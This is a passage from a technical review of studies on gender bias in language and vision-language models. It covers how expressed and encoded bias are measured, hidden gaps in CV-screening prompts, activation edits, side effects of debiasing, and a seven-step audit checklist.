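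The results were mixed. On BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social groups, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43.2% to 76.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 64.5% to 94.8% in Mistral 7B. On StereoSet, it lowered the share from 81.6% to 74.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 78.4% to 69.0% in Qwen 2.5 32B. For QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, the share fell from 85.1% to 68.1% on questions about gender and socioeconomic status.

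Pearman and colleagues also labelled 257 of the reasoning chains by hand and used classifiers to label 27,308 more. The one behaviour associated with correct answers was acknowledging that the question gave too little information. Some chains were logically sound but still ended in a biased answer. Pearman and colleagues suspect that the improvements come from familiarity with the test material, in which case they may not carry over to ordinary use.

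Pearman and colleagues' evidence from inside the models is weaker. They trained probes to predict which answer a model would choose from its activations during the reasoning. The probes were accurate in most layers, with or without reasoning, and the researchers conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the model. But the probes were trained to predict the answer rather than gender, and a model's activations have to contain its answer at some point. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations would change the answer.

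### Expressed and encoded bias

Expressed bias appears in a model's outputs, while encoded bias is a stereotyped pattern in its activations. Earlier studies often found only a weak relation between the two, but measured them on different texts. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured both on the same prompts.

Their prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", state no gender. They covered 14 professions and 16 sports, with months, languages, diseases and colours as controls. For each profession, a model wrote 60 continuations, and a larger model labelled the person in each one female, male or neutral. If $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ are the three counts, the expressed bias of profession $e$ is

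$$\text{bias}(e) = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}$$

To summarise all the professions, Bouchouchi and colleagues measured how far each one lies from the average bias $\mu$:

$$\text{Polarization} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} \frac{|\text{bias}(e) - \mu|}{1 + |\mu|}$$

where $N$ is the number of professions. Subtracting $\mu$ removes a model's general lean towards one gender. A model that wrote "he" for every profession would therefore score zero, so this measure needs a separate check on the general lean.

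To measure encoded bias, they projected the activation at the last token onto a gender direction and compared the professions' spread along it with their spread along 200 random directions. They then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on more than 12,000 examples from bias datasets and repeated both measurements.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the expressed bias for "electrician" shrank from −0.90 to −0.17. The professions also moved closer together along the gender direction, but their spread stayed above the range for random directions. Encoded bias did fall, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. After training, the order of the professions along the direction still resembled their order by expressed bias in the original model.

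Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this direction. Removing it from every layer of the original Llama cut the polarization for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as the training had. Much of the original model's stereotyping therefore depended on this direction. Prompting the model for traditional gender roles after the training also brought the stereotypes back, though a model has to represent a stereotype to describe it on request.

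Ordinary writing tasks are a better test of whether the encoded stereotype still affects what the model writes. Bouchouchi and colleagues asked Llama for short reading exercises for English learners and for bedtime stories, using the same professions. Training reduced the polarization in the exercises from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not reduce it in the stories. Testing only short prompts and exercises would have made the training look successful.

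The relation between encoded and expressed bias may depend on the model. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the two for seven categories of female stereotypes and found a correlation of 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, but a weaker match in BERT.

Reducing expressed bias can even increase the amount of gender information inside a model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe learns a person's gender from the activations for a biography. Their measure, called compression, compares the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels without the activations and with them:

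$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its figures only make sense this way round. With two genders, each label takes one bit to encode without the activations. The last layer of the smaller BERT model had a compression of 23.47, so with its activations the labels took only about 0.043 bits per biography.

One remedy was further training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It improved BERT's results on three bias tests but raised compression slightly, to 24.63. Retraining the larger BERT model on text with the gendered words replaced lowered compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying the same remedy after the original training lowered it only to 20.34. Even at 11.98, a label takes just 0.083 bits, so gender was still very easy to read.

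That is not necessarily a fault. Biographies usually contain "he" or "she", so a model that represents the person's gender is correctly representing the text. But the prompts used by Bouchouchi and colleagues don't specify a gender, so the differences between professions reflect associations the model has learned. A study of encoded bias should distinguish these two cases.

### A female signal that fades before the answer

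In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a signal can disappear in the last layers. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of workers in 15 occupations, with the workers' faces hidden or missing. A person checked every image and discarded those with visible signs of gender.

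When asked to describe what the worker was doing, three of the four models almost always used neutral words. Marin-Llobet and colleagues then told the models to guess whether the person was male or female. The table gives the range of "male" answers across the four models.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% to 58% |
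| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% to 97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% to 97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% to 73% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% to 40% |

To see what the models represented internally, they compared the activation for each patch of an image with a list of gendered words. The score of a patch is the average over its 20 nearest words:

$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for a female word such as "mother" and −1 for a male word such as "father". The score of an image uses the 5% of patches with the strongest signal.

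For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the representation leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed towards the last layer and sometimes became male. For construction workers and firefighters, the male signal lasted through the whole network. No occupation combined a male signal inside the network with mostly female answers.

The version of one model without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same collapse. The pattern therefore seems to arise in the original training, and later training strengthens it. It also seems specific to images, because when the models received only an occupation's name, the female signal for jobs such as nurse and florist grew stronger in the late layers.

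Marin-Llobet and colleagues also changed the activations, because a representation can be close to gendered words without affecting the answer. Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made female answers less common. Adding a female direction there turned a male answer into a female one, while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The middle layers can therefore influence the guess, but it is still unclear what weakens the female signal later. Some of the generated figures may also have contained male cues that affected the models but that the human checker missed. Real photographs gave similar results, but only for construction workers and nurses.

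If the target is equal odds, such a model misses it both internally and in its answers. Its internal lean towards "woman" for a hairdresser is a stereotype, and answering "male" 97% of the time is a bias in the other direction. A test that looked only for stereotyped answers would find few for hairdressers.

### Hiring prompts that looked fair

The CV example shows how a fair result can depend on a bare prompt. Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real CVs from information technology, changing the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the models that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly told them not to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

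With only these elements, the four open models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. The table shows results averaged over the four instructions, with Meta as the employer. Each figure is a difference in interview rates in percentage points, and a positive number means the rate was higher for women or Black candidates.

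| Model | Gender, simple | Gender, Meta | Gender, Meta, edited | Race, simple | Race, Meta | Race, Meta, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 12% is for race. The gender gaps were mostly smaller, but they also appeared in commercial models. With the Meta text, the average advantage for women was 6.1 points in GPT-4o, 4.9 in Claude 4 Sonnet and 2.6 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test.

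Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured women and Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it left them at a similar size. The gaps also favoured the same groups with text from Palantir and a job in Texas, so the cause remains unknown.

The models may have had a preference all along that the simple test didn't reveal, partly because the test was too easy for candidates to pass. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% with the Meta text. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a small preference to change the decision. The two models whose acceptance rates fell most, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, also developed the largest gaps.

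With the Meta text, asking for a short explanation before the decision removed most of the racial gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With that instruction, GPT-4o and Gemini both favoured women by an average of 7.8 points.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and described her background in government work as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience in modern technology companies. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and the bias shows only when one compares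 the two.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations. They calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial texts. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the average activations for the two groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, the direction $u$ is

$$u = \frac{(r_+ - r_-)/\sigma}{\|(r_+ - r_-)/\sigma\|}$$

The fixed-value edit held the activation's position along each direction at the midpoint between the two groups, at every token and in every layer. Setting the position to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

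The edit brought the average racial gaps below 1 point and reduced Mistral's gender gap from 6.8 to 2.4. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Before the edit, Mistral favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and afterwards it favoured the other candidates by 1.0. The directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, so the edit seems to act on a fairly general representation.

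The edit worked less well under individual instructions than the averages suggest. In Gemma 3 12B, the average gender gap after the edit was 0.7 points. But the model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and both gaps were larger than before the edit. Some of this may be chance, since each percentage is based on 222 decisions.

The edit also changed how often the models accepted candidates. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate with the Meta text rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain Gemma's rise, because acceptance increased for both races, from 48% to 67% for white candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the models lost 0.1 to 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. Karvonen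 and Marks did not test whether the edited models still use the correct pronouns.

### Whether encoded gender matters when outputs are fair

One view is that only outputs can harm anyone, so a developer should stop once the outputs are fair. A model can encode information without using it, as BERT did with information about where phrases begin. A model also needs gender for pronouns, and it needs to associate nurses with women to answer a question about who works in nursing. Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove such associations. They rescaled each coordinate, so the direction they edited generally differs from the plain difference between the averages. A linear probe might therefore still detect gender after the edit, even though the hiring gaps shrank.

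Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give another reason not to judge a model by how much gender it encodes. When they trained BERT to predict occupations from biographies, gender became much harder to read from its last layers. They suggest that much of the bias in such systems comes from the classifier on top. The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because it can treat women and men differently only if its input still contains gender or something correlated with it. But if they are partly right, removing more gender information from the representation would leave some of the bias in place.

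Removing a concept can also do harm. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) studied race using the words "black" and "white", which can mean colours or racial groups. It found that training a model to be harmless can make it less likely to represent the racial meaning when the context is ambiguous, and that this can increase implicit bias because the model then fails to detect the bias. The study did not test gender, but something similar might happen there.

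The opposing view starts from the fact that a developer can test only some of the contexts in which people will use a model. Llama's bedtime stories and Mistral's interview decisions were both biased after simpler tests had looked good. In both cases, removing or editing a gender direction reduced the bias, so the encoded signal was contributing to it. (For the stories, Bouchouchi and colleagues showed this in the original model and in the trained model when a prompt called for stereotypes, but not in the trained model under ordinary prompts.)

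Encoded gender matters more when other programs use a model's activations directly. An image search or a CV-ranking system may use these vectors, called embeddings, without asking the model for an answer. Refusals and careful wording then offer no protection, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out. A new classifier trained on the embeddings could also learn to rely on gender, even if the original model did not. In the biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, the gender gap largely returned when they refitted the classifier, even after perfect linear erasure.

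Further training is another risk because it could alter the layers that keep a gender signal out of the answer while leaving the signal itself in place. Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, and neither did Bouchouchi, Karvonen or their co-authors. How often it happens is unknown.

The second view is a more convincing reason to keep testing than to delete gender, because a model needs gender whenever the text states it. When "My friend is a nurse" produces a strong female signal, the developer has reason to look for tasks where that signal affects the output.

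### Effects on other attributes, groups and languages

A correction for gender can also make a model less fair in other respects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to prefer the right answers to gender questions from the BBQ benchmark, then tested them on the benchmark's other topics. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and the other half give enough information to identify the right person. The table shows how accuracy on questions about physical appearance changed, in percentage points.

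| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

The overall scores improved, but all three models became more likely to judge people by their appearance without evidence. In Llama, accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability. The training may have made the models more likely to choose a person, which would raise accuracy when the text contains the answer but lower it otherwise. That can't explain all the results, because accuracy on ambiguous questions about age and race rose in all three models.

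Tests that compare only women and men can miss other gender-related harms. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) examined 12 models trained on human preferences and found harms to gender minorities that existing benchmarks did not detect.

A good result in English may also not hold in another language. In the personality ratings that Choi and colleagues collected, the same model could match the human difference between women and men in English and exaggerate it in Korean. One model came close to the human average in Japanese only because errors on different parts of the scale cancelled out.

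### Seven checks in order

These checks start with the effect the developer tried to remove, then look for damage and for effects in new settings. Before testing, the developer should choose the target and the largest acceptable gap, and measure how much results vary between identical runs. The developer should also run every test on the original model, because a score for the edited model alone does not show what the edit changed.

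1. Test fresh pairs of texts. They should use jobs, names and sentence patterns that played no part in the correction, in several formats, with refusals counted separately. The correction has failed if the gap returns for new jobs. It has also failed if the gap closed only because the model now refuses, or writes "he" for everyone.

2. Steer the gender signal inside the model, as in the white-box audit by Cyberey and colleagues, and compare the effect with that of random directions. Failure means that a CV score still rises or falls with the signal even though changing the name had no effect. A flat result is weaker evidence, because the direction may miss part of the model's gender representation.

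3. Test factual gender. The prompts should include words such as "king" and "sister", stated pronouns including "they", and sentences such as "The nurse put on his coat because". A model fails if it becomes unsure of the pronoun after "the king" or replaces a pronoun that the text has stated. This needs its own test because, as *GKnow* found, stereotype benchmarks can hide the loss.

4. Run the whole task in realistic conditions, with a real job description, full-length documents, a limit on the number of interviews and every language in which people will use the system. A gap that was absent from the short prompts is a failure. So are large gaps in opposite directions under different instructions, even if their average is close to zero.

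5. Repeat the tests for other attributes, such as race, age, disability and appearance, and include non-binary people. Ambiguous questions need a separate score. The warning sign is a fall for one group or one type of question while the total improves.

6. Measure general ability and ordinary behaviour. Knowledge tests and fluency scores can reveal broad damage, but the developer should also check how often the model accepts candidates or approves loans. A model that treats women and men equally but accepts far more applicants than before has changed the employer's hiring standard as well as its bias.

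7. Repeat the checks after any further training. If the correction uses a gender direction, the developer should calculate it again, because training may have moved the representation. If another program will use the embeddings, the test should include a new classifier trained on them. The correction has failed if training on unrelated material brings the gap back, or if the new classifier treats women and men with the same qualifications differently.
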